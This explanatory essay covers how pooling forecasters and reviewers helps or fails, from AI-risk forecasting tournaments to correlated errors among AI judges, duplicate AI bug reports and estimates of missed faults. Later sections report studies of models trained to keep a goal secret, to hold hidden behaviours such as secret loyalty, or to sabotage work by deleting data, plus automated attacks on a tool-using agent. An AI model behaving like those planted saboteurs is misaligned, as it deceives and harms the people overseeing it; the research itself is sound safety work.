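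On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, accuracy levelled off more slowly. When analysts drew random groups from the people who had answered the same question, average accuracy still improved slightly as groups grew beyond 100 forecasters. But results varied little between groups of the same size once they had around 30 members, and a comparison across questions showed little practical difference between ten forecasters and 30. The gains may also be overstated, because larger groups are more likely to include recent forecasts, made when the answer was easier to predict.

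A bigger panel can be less accurate if its new members are worse than the existing ones. Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots, and compares teams of them with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best bot alone scored −4.5 in early 2026, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at around 50 bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, at −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. This means the larger team gave roughly 11% less probability to what actually happened than the professionals did.

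The decline shows that averaging in every available forecaster can make estimates less accurate. It doesn't show that 274 equally good forecasters would do worse than ten, because these teams added bots in order of skill.

For decisions between two options, the best panel may also be small. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, reports that groups of about five to seven are likely to beat larger ones on questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are misleading, and each person is right 80% of the time on the easy ones and 45% on the misleading ones. One person then gets 62.5% of the answers right, and a majority vote among seven people gets 68% right. A majority vote among 101 people gets only 58% right, because the large panel is almost always right on the easy questions but usually wrong on the misleading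 ones.

### Should reviewers talk first?

Discussion can add information or spread errors. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* reports an experiment in which crowds were less accurate when people saw the consensus before answering than when they saw nothing. Seeing the most recent or most confident answers made little difference. Showing people the consensus probably raises r in the formula, so a panel should collect every member's estimate before sharing any of them.

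But Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which discussion helped. Groups of five discussed each question for a minute and agreed on an answer, and the average from a few such groups was more accurate than the average of a large crowd of individuals. Stafford finds the result compelling but would like another team to replicate it. The two experiments are compatible if people learn more from reasons than from a bare number. The hospital could therefore collect private estimates, let small groups compare their reasons, and only then take an average.

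### Two camps on AI risk

AI catastrophe is a harder case, because people have had plenty of time to exchange reasons and still disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 experts on AI and other global threats and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They answered questions alone and in teams, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that helped others improve their answers.

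According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, for extinction caused by AI, the experts' figure was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' estimate was therefore about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and six times for any cause. Months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other.

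The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its forecast substantially.

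They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. So the groups' disagreement was not just a misunderstanding, and most of it may last well beyond 2030.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Combining forecasts improved accuracy a lot, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median was no more accurate than extending existing trends.

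Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Knowledge across many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
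| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but that doesn't show that their higher risk estimates are more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. Choosing the most accurate forecasters, as Mannes and colleagues recommend, would therefore not reveal which camp is right about extinction. Someone could also be right that AI will advance quickly and wrong about how dangerous that is.

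### The newest panel

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts. On some broad questions, the experts and superforecasters now nearly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 of them who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Both groups had seen nine more months of AI progress, which may have done more than argument to bring their ratings together.

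In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it is that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts answered both in general and under assumptions about how fast AI will advance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

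| AI catastrophe | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | Four AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

For both 2050 and 2100, experts consider a catastrophe five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. They may therefore disagree about catastrophe partly because they disagree about how quickly AI will advance, which will become clear sooner than whether a catastrophe happens. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Because the models learned from similar data, they may provide fewer than four independent forecasts.

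In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 AI experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10% or more, which is over 30 times LEAP's estimate of 0.3% by 2030. Both surveys had hundreds of participants, so a few unusual answers are unlikely to explain the gap. The surveys probably differ in what counts as a catastrophe and in who took part, and a larger sample would not correct either difference.

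### Why more people from one camp don't help

Each person's error has a part that the whole camp shares and a part that is their own. In the simplest version of the model, r is the proportion of the variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging more people shrinks only the individual part. Adding a thousand skeptics would therefore give a very precise estimate of what skeptics believe, but it would not make those beliefs more likely to be right.

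Suppose errors within each of two camps have a correlation of 0.5, errors in different camps are independent, and everyone is equally accurate. Ten people from one camp are then equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasters, while five from each camp are equivalent to 3.3. One person from each camp is equivalent to two independent forecasters, which is more than any number of people from a single camp. Real camps probably share some errors, so the benefit of mixing camps would be smaller.

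Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions about the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but that AI experts underestimated it too. Combining all three groups would have reduced the superforecasters' error, but the combined forecast would still have been too low. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions and contracts in which crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

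An average across the camps depends on whom the organiser invited. With equal numbers from the two sides of the institute's small project, the mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. With four concerned participants and 18 skeptics, it is under 4%. The average also depends on the method used, since the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Perhaps hardly anyone in either camp would accept any of these figures.

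A 10% chance of catastrophe is still a reasonable estimate for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right probability, and who may need a single number to decide how much to spend on prevention. But weighting the camps equally is a judgment about their arguments, and the number of people in each camp is a poor substitute for that judgment. Anyone who publishes the 10% should also publish the 20% and the 0.12%, since a reader who trusts one camp more will want a different average.

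### One person's warning

Suppose nine of the hospital's reviewers put the chance of a serious privacy leak this year at 0.1%, and the tenth, who has noticed that the chatbot never checks who is asking, puts it at 30%. The mean is about 3%, but the median, which both the tournament and the AI forecasts used, is 0.1%. Using the median helps if the tenth reviewer is merely nervous, because it keeps a bad estimate from distorting the result, but if the reviewer is right, the panel's forecast leaves out the most useful information any of its members had.

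The hospital can't distinguish these cases from the number alone, so it needs the reviewer's reasons. LEAP's forecasters also explain in writing how they think a major AI harm might happen, and they most often mention cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Ranking the explanations by popularity would put a danger that only one person had thought of near the bottom, so a panel that wants to find risks should also read the rare explanations.

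A panel that keeps every warning also keeps the false alarms. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to a dangerous answer and a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| Objections needed to flag an answer | Dangerous answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 64% |
| Two | 61% | 26% |
| A majority | almost none | almost none |

If checking an answer takes a pharmacist five minutes, the hospital should act on a single objection and accept that some checks will be wasted. If each objection meant switching the chatbot off for a day, the hospital might wait for a second one, though it would then miss 39% of the dangerous answers instead of 12%. It can also show a lone objection and the reasons for it to the other 19 reviewers, then ask for their estimates again before averaging them.

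## Do many AI reviewers count as many reviewers?

An organisation has to recruit 100 people to get 100 human reviewers, but it can get 100 AI reviewers by running the same program 100 times or using models from several companies. Adding AI reviewers helps little, though, if they all overlook the same things.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured this most closely for AI judges, where several models answer the same question and the majority decides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model had to say whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if its answer differed from their most common one.

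The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five models were already equivalent to 2.0, or 90% of that, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. In about half of the mistakes on those questions, the models reported a contradiction where people saw none. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

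The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). Nine independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

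For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8 independent judges, using a simulated panel drawn from the hundred human answers to each question. The comparison favours people because their most common answer counts as correct. If most people misread a sentence, the models that read it properly are marked wrong. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and models, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

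Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, which found that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

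Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern when models had to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Their main panel of ten judges, five small open models each using two styles of prompt, was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The style of prompt did not affect how correlated the errors were. Judges from different model families had less similar errors on one set of questions but not on another, and the panel was equivalent to fewer than four independent judges on both.

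Hossain and colleagues also tested six leading commercial models. The table shows results for 400 questions on mixed topics and 300 about safety.

| Panel | Effective number, mixed topics | Majority correct, mixed topics | Effective number, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small models | 3.8 | 60% | 3.0 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93% | 1.4 | 68% |
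| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Those six and five small-model judges | 3.8 | 92% | 3.1 | 71% |

The three strongest models on mixed topics were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and the ten weak judges to 3.8, yet the three models' majority vote was far more accurate. (Ties counted as wrong, which lowered the ten judges' accuracy somewhat.) The effective number measures how much a panel gains from having several members, so an excellent panel can have a lower number than a poor one.

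Strong and weak models made different mistakes. On mixed topics, the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different companies. Adding the small models to the six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of reviewers on those topics and raised accuracy slightly. On the safety questions, adding them raised accuracy by four percentage points (12 of 300 questions), which might be chance.

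### A vote is not a search

In both studies, models voted on answers to questions chosen for them, so neither study measured how well they discover faults. A model that looks for faults in a chatbot decides what to ask, and two runs of the same model can go in different directions. A panel that pools its findings also needs only one member to find a given fault.

In Kohli's data, the average judge was right on 68% of the main set of 1,000 questions and the majority on 72%, but at least one of the nine judges was right on 949. With only three possible answers, some of those successes must have been lucky guesses, and somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. But if checking is easy, a panel can be valuable for finding right answers even when taking a majority vote is useless.

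The shared errors still reduced the benefit. At least one of the nine models was right 95% of the time. With independent judges who had the average error rate, at least one would be right 89% of the time in a group of two and 97% in a group of three. By this measure too, the nine models did about as well as two or three independent judges.

### Duplicates on the Linux security list

Many people have searched the code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers, with similar AI tools. The kernel's developers keep a private mailing list for reports of security flaws. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), said the list used to get two or three reports a week, then about ten a week as people sent in worthless AI-generated reports, and then five to ten a day in early 2026.

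By then, most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Tarreau also noticed that different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In *Documentation*, a May message to other kernel developers, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of one bug within two days.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, also wrote that separate groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, noted similar floods of reports at BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses.

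Linux creator Linus Torvalds blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and telling people about fixes that were already weeks old, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

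The Linux kernel team then changed its rules. Developers normally keep a security flaw secret until they have fixed it, so that attackers can't use it first. The kernel documentation page *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Reporters must still withhold the code that triggers the bug and offer it to maintainers privately.

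The maintainers describe the duplicates without giving a rate, but judging by the totals, the tools seem to have found many new bugs. If half of the reports in early 2026 were duplicates, the list would still have received between 17 and 35 different reports a week, roughly ten times as many as two years before. According to the documentation, most reports to the security team turn out to be about ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but don't need a private list.

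More duplicates can be a sign of better reviewers. If each reviewer's chance of finding a bug rises, the panel finds more bugs and its members' findings overlap more. Both seem to have happened on the Linux list, though more people were probably searching as well.

Large numbers of searchers can produce duplicates even if any two of them find mostly different things. If 1,000 people run the same tool on the kernel and each has a 0.3% chance of finding a particular bug, three of them will report it on average, even though any two people's lists will hardly overlap. Together they have a 95% chance of finding the bug, so one more person with the same tool adds almost nothing to the chance of finding it, but could still find a rarer one.

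Some maintainers concluded that anyone who asks an AI model a similar question will get a similar result. When Torvalds proposed that bugs found with standard AI tools are never secret, Tarreau, who had used the tools, replied that this was "only 99.9% true", because results depend a lot on how people work with a tool and even more on luck. According to the kernel documentation, AI can be an efficient way to find bugs in rarely explored areas. A newcomer with the same tool as everyone else might therefore do best to use it on code that others have ignored, although flaws in obscure code may affect few users.

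### More attacks, same kinds of fault

Automated red teaming shows more clearly what happens when only the number of runs changes. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in a set-up where it could use email, files and other tools. They ran up to 100 copies of an automated attacker for a minute each, and the copies differed only in the random numbers that steered their searches.

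The attackers found four kinds of fault in about 20 runs. Increasing to 100 runs added no new kinds, but the number of successful attacks kept growing and reached 54. With a filter in front of the model, the attackers found only one kind of fault however many copies ran, although 50 copies made 27 successful attacks.

The curve may have flattened partly because of how the researchers sorted the faults. Their categories were broad, such as reading a secret or writing to a file, and the model had only 12 tools, so there may have been few kinds left to find. As with the hospital's list, narrower categories might have kept the curve rising, since some of the 54 successes might need different repairs.

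The numbers are also uncertain. In another part of the study, the same attacker raised from zero to 16 alerts depending on the random numbers it used, and most alerts across the experiments were false alarms. The paper's count of 13 verified attacks doesn't include the 54, so it is unclear how many of the 54 were real.

Bhatt and colleagues also varied the attackers. A panel of three different attackers succeeded twice and found two kinds of fault, while one attacker with several improvements succeeded five times but found only one kind. These totals are too small to support firm conclusions.

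An AI reviewer can also avoid repeating itself if it is shown what has already been tried. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) had a model list specific harmful outcomes and then write tests for each one. The model was given its earlier tests for the same outcome and had to make the next one different. Its tests covered about 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes and twice as many sequences of actions as those from simpler methods. But these gains are in the variety of the tests, and a test can look for a fault the system doesn't have.

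### Searching for planted flaws

The best evidence that extra AI reviewers can help comes from tests on models with a planted flaw. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, describes a game that the company first gave to teams of human researchers. Players investigate a model that Anthropic trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and they win if they identify the goal. People can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start afresh many times, so researchers can measure its success rate.

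A single AI investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings automatically, the success rate rose to 42%. More runs of the same AI model can therefore help, at least when each run has a low but real chance of success.

The increase could have been larger. TAO Daily's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety* reports that each panel had ten investigators. If each had a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one should have found it 75% of the time. Anthropic measured the 13% on this same model and goal, so it already reflects anything the investigators tend to overlook, and shared blind spots can't easily explain the difference. If ten is the right number and each investigator did as much work as one working alone, the panels must often have found the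 goal but left it out when they combined their findings.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

Later experiments covered more flaws and showed that repeated runs help find some much more than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any guess was right.

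With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. If it had the same chance of success with every model, a panel of five runs would find 89% of the behaviours. But it nearly always noticed flattery, which appeared in ordinary answers, and often missed behaviours that appeared only in certain situations. At the extreme, if it always found the same 35.5% of behaviours and never found the rest, a thousand runs would do no better than one. The actual share found by five runs would be somewhere between 35.5% and 89%.

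Changing the investigator's tools could help where repetition didn't. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when the investigator could only chat, it never identified one planted behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, in one of the models. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 88% of runs. The best tool overall used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate across all 56 models from 35.5% to 58.0%.

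However, new tools didn't always help. One meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, and the best tool's gains largely disappeared on the models Sheshadri and colleagues had made hardest to audit.

A tool with a lower average success rate can still improve a panel. When the investigator could also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it did much better on one behaviour and much worse on another.

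| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Suppose a panel has two runs and has to find one of these two behaviours. At these rates, two runs with chat alone would succeed 73% of the time, two with Petri's conversations 85%, and one of each about 85%. Choosing chat alone for its higher overall success rate would therefore produce the worst pair. The example favours variety because Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours for their contrast.

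### Adding a person

Few experiments have compared panels of AI reviewers with panels that also include people. The closest is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, starting from about 700 instructions. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

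The researcher identified all five models correctly. The AI auditor's own report and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The AI auditor had noticed the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

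So the person may have helped mainly by not relying on an average. A second AI model with instructions to read the 50 most worrying conversations might have done equally well, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't test a human working without the AI auditor, so we can't tell how much the AI contributed. The test was also fairly easy, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The AI auditor would have caught all three on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's public ones.

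There are other reasons to expect people and AI models to miss different things. In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and human peer reviewers focused on different aspects of the same papers. In Kohli's main experiment, human disagreement about a question explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the AI panel and independent judges, so the models must have shared many mistakes on questions that people didn't find especially difficult. A person could catch some of those mistakes, and a model could catch things that tired or hurried people overlook.

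Adding one person who misses different problems than an AI reviewer does could help the hospital as much as many extra AI runs. Suppose its chatbot has 100 problems, and each run of the AI reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each of 60 of them but only a 0.2% chance of finding each of the other 40. Twenty runs would find about 61 problems, and 100 runs would find about 67. Twenty runs plus a pharmacist with a 20% chance of finding each of the 100 problems would find about 69.

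The 80 extra runs might still cost less than the pharmacist's time. But they would also produce about 960 repeat reports of the first 60 problems, and someone would have to sort through those to find the six new problems.

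## How can a panel estimate what it has missed?

A panel can roughly estimate how many problems it missed from the overlap between its reviewers' findings. Suppose two teams test the hospital's chatbot separately. Team A reports 30 problems and team B reports 24, with 12 on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of team A's 30 problems, or 40%. If team B is equally good at finding the problems that team A missed, its 24 problems are 40% of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 problems, so they would have missed about 18.

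Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch carry a mark. The estimated total is

(first catch × second catch) / number in both,

which for the two teams is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The result is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the teams had shared ten problems, the estimate would be 72, with 28 missing. If they had shared 15, it would be 48, with nine missing.

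### When overlap misleads

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that all problems are equally easy to find, that staff match the reports correctly, and that every report describes a real problem. The teams don't need to be equally good overall. The table gives examples of what happens when an assumption fails, for a chatbot that really has 60 problems.

| What goes wrong | Problems on both lists | Estimated total |
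|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 60 |
| Both teams follow the same checklist | 16 | 45 |
| The teams divide the topics between them | 8 | 90 |
| Half of the problems are much easier to find | 17 | 42 |
| Staff wrongly merge four pairs of problems | 16 | 45 |
| Staff overlook four matches | 8 | 90 |
| Team B also reports six false alarms | 12 | 75 |

In the example with easy problems, team A finds 80% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half, and team B finds 70% and 10%. Together the teams find 37 problems and estimate that they missed about five, but they actually missed 23.

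If the true total is N, the estimate comes to roughly

N × E[p_A] E[p_B] / E[p_A p_B],

where p_A and p_B are the two teams' chances of finding a given problem and E is the average over all problems. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to find the same problems easy, and too high if they tend to find different ones easy.

A varied panel can therefore find more problems and still produce a much worse estimate. The chatbot in the example has 100 problems, 50 medical and 50 security, and each reviewer finds 40% of the problems in their own field and 2% of the others. On average, two pharmacists find 21 problems each and have about eight in common, which gives an estimated total of 55. A pharmacist and a security tester also find 21 each but have only about 0.8 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 550. Nearly half the time they have none in common, and the formula gives no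 answer.

The hospital can avoid this by hiring two people from each field and making a separate estimate for each topic. The two pharmacists each find 20 of the medical problems and have eight in common, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50, which is correct. The two security testers get the same result for security.

No calculation can correct for a blind spot that everyone shares. Suppose the chatbot has another 40 problems that appear only in Vietnamese, which nobody on team A or team B reads. The teams still report 30 and 24 problems, with 12 in common, and conclude that 18 are missing, but 58 are. If both teams could find all 100 problems equally well, they would have only about seven in common. The blind spot increases their overlap, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

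Red teamers who start from the same materials can develop the same blind spots. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that people who reused existing datasets of harmful prompts also adopted the datasets' categories of harm and overlooked risks outside them. Two teams that build their tests from the same dataset could therefore agree closely and still miss the same risks, as could several copies of one AI model.

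### Will the next report be new?

A different method asks how likely the next report is to describe a new problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, and it is now known as the *Good–Turing estimate*. If s of n reports describe a problem that nobody else reported, the estimated chance is

s / n.

To see why, suppose the hospital has 200 reports, 40 of which are singletons, and that one picked at random arrived last. It would have been new only if it was one of the 40, so the chance is 20%. The next report should have about the same chance of being new, or slightly less. This doesn't show how many problems remain, because the 20% could come from one common problem or a thousand rare ones.

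Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest use the rare species they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzers, the programs that test software with random inputs. It treats each input as an insect and each bug, or each path through the software's code, as a species. If a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a bug, testers can still use the method to estimate the risk that its next input will expose one.

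Böhme tested the approach on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer, even though it chose new inputs partly based on what it had already found, which the method doesn't account for.

However, a fuzzer's random inputs can differ greatly from what people do with a program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore apply the same fraction, s/n, to reports from people who try software before its release. They treat it as an upper estimate of the share of users who will meet a defect that testing missed. They checked this estimate in a simulation with 20 equally common bugs.

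| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Tests in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 100% |

The estimate is slightly too high on average, but a company runs its test only once, and a single estimate can be too low. With 25 reports, this happened in 47% of the simulated tests. The 89% for 100 reports offers little reassurance, because about 89% of those tests had found all 20 bugs, and when a test had missed a bug, the estimate was nearly always too low. A company should treat s/n as a best guess and leave a margin for error.

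The estimate also depends on whether the panel counts reports or people. If 1,000 people try the chatbot and file 100 reports, including 20 singletons (problems reported only once), the next report has about a 20% chance of being new, but the next person has only about a 2% chance of finding something new. The panel needs to keep duplicate reports in the data, because a list with one entry per bug would make every bug a singleton. If the testers are red teamers, the estimate applies to similar red teamers and may not hold for ordinary users.

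### Chao's estimate

One busy red teamer can file 50 versions of the same jailbreak, which makes singletons look rarer than they are. It is safer to treat each reviewer as one sample and count a problem once per reviewer, however many times that person reported it. The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimate that works this way. If k reviewers have taken part, Q₁ is the number of problems that exactly one of them found and Q₂ the number that exactly two found, the estimated number of missing problems is

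((k − 1) / k) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

For teams A and B, k is 2, Q₁ is 30 and Q₂ is 12, which gives an estimate of about 19 missed problems, close to the 18 from capture-recapture. The reasoning is that if many problems were found once and few were found twice, most problems must be hard to find, so the panel has probably missed many.

Chao's estimate is a lower bound. It is about right on average if reviewers from one pool work independently and all problems are equally hard to find. If some problems are harder to find than others, the true number is higher than the estimate, as in the earlier example of 100 problems, half with a detection probability of 0.58 and half with 0.02.

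| Reviewers | Problems found | Chao's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 57 |
| 10 | 59 | 81 |
| 20 | 67 | 100 |

With five reviewers, nearly all the problems found twice are easy, so the estimate contains little information about the hard half. With 20 reviewers, about 12 find each easy problem, so the problems that only one or two people found are nearly all hard. The final estimate is exact because the hard problems in this example are all equally hard. If there were a long tail of ever rarer problems, the estimate would stay too low.

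### Tests on documents with known faults

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared such estimates with the true number of faults. It used inspections by NASA software professionals, who had worked alone on four requirements documents, each in two versions. Two of the documents were training examples with 29 and 27 known faults, and the other two were real specifications whose faults were found later in development. The researchers assembled every possible panel of a given size and calculated the estimate each would have produced.

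The estimates were usually too low. No method was reliable with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even one of the better methods was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, the methods that allowed for some faults being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%.

Even an error of this size matters, because the panel wants to know how many faults it has missed. Suppose a panel finds 20 of 29 faults and estimates the total at 26, about 10% too low. It then expects six more faults when there are nine.

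Chao's estimate was generally the closest to the truth, but it was occasionally far too high. With five inspectors, it also failed about 5% of the time because no fault was on exactly two lists. Briand and colleagues preferred the *jackknife*, which in its simplest form estimates the number of missing faults as (k − 1)/k times the number of singletons, where k is the number of inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a 2004 review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little experience of using these estimates in practice.

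*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried correcting low estimates by the percentage by which an organisation's past estimates had been off, and found both theoretical and empirical reasons against doing so. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, instead separated the faults into groups before estimating, for instance by how many inspectors had found them, and concluded that this could help.

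Estimating what reviewers have missed is probably harder in AI testing than in these experiments. The training documents were only 16 and 17 pages long, and every inspector could read all of them. Nobody can read everything a chatbot might say, so its reviewers' lists are likely to overlap less, which makes any estimate less certain.

### Narrower groups, more missing problems

All these estimates depend on when two reports count as the same. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of phrases that improve a language model's instructions. For each of five sets of tasks, they collected 180 phrases in three separate runs and used Chao's estimate to work out how many existed in total.

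When two phrases had to share at least half of their combined words to count as the same, nearly every phrase was new and there seemed to be no limit to how many could be found. When they had to share only a quarter, the same data gave totals of about 191 to 550, depending on the tasks. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the search seems close to finished depends on how the phrases are grouped, not on the task.

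The estimates were unstable in other ways. For one set of tasks, the estimated total was 337 when a small model proposed the phrases and 1,061 when a leading model did. Leaving out one of the three runs could change the estimate of 337 to between 159 and 498.

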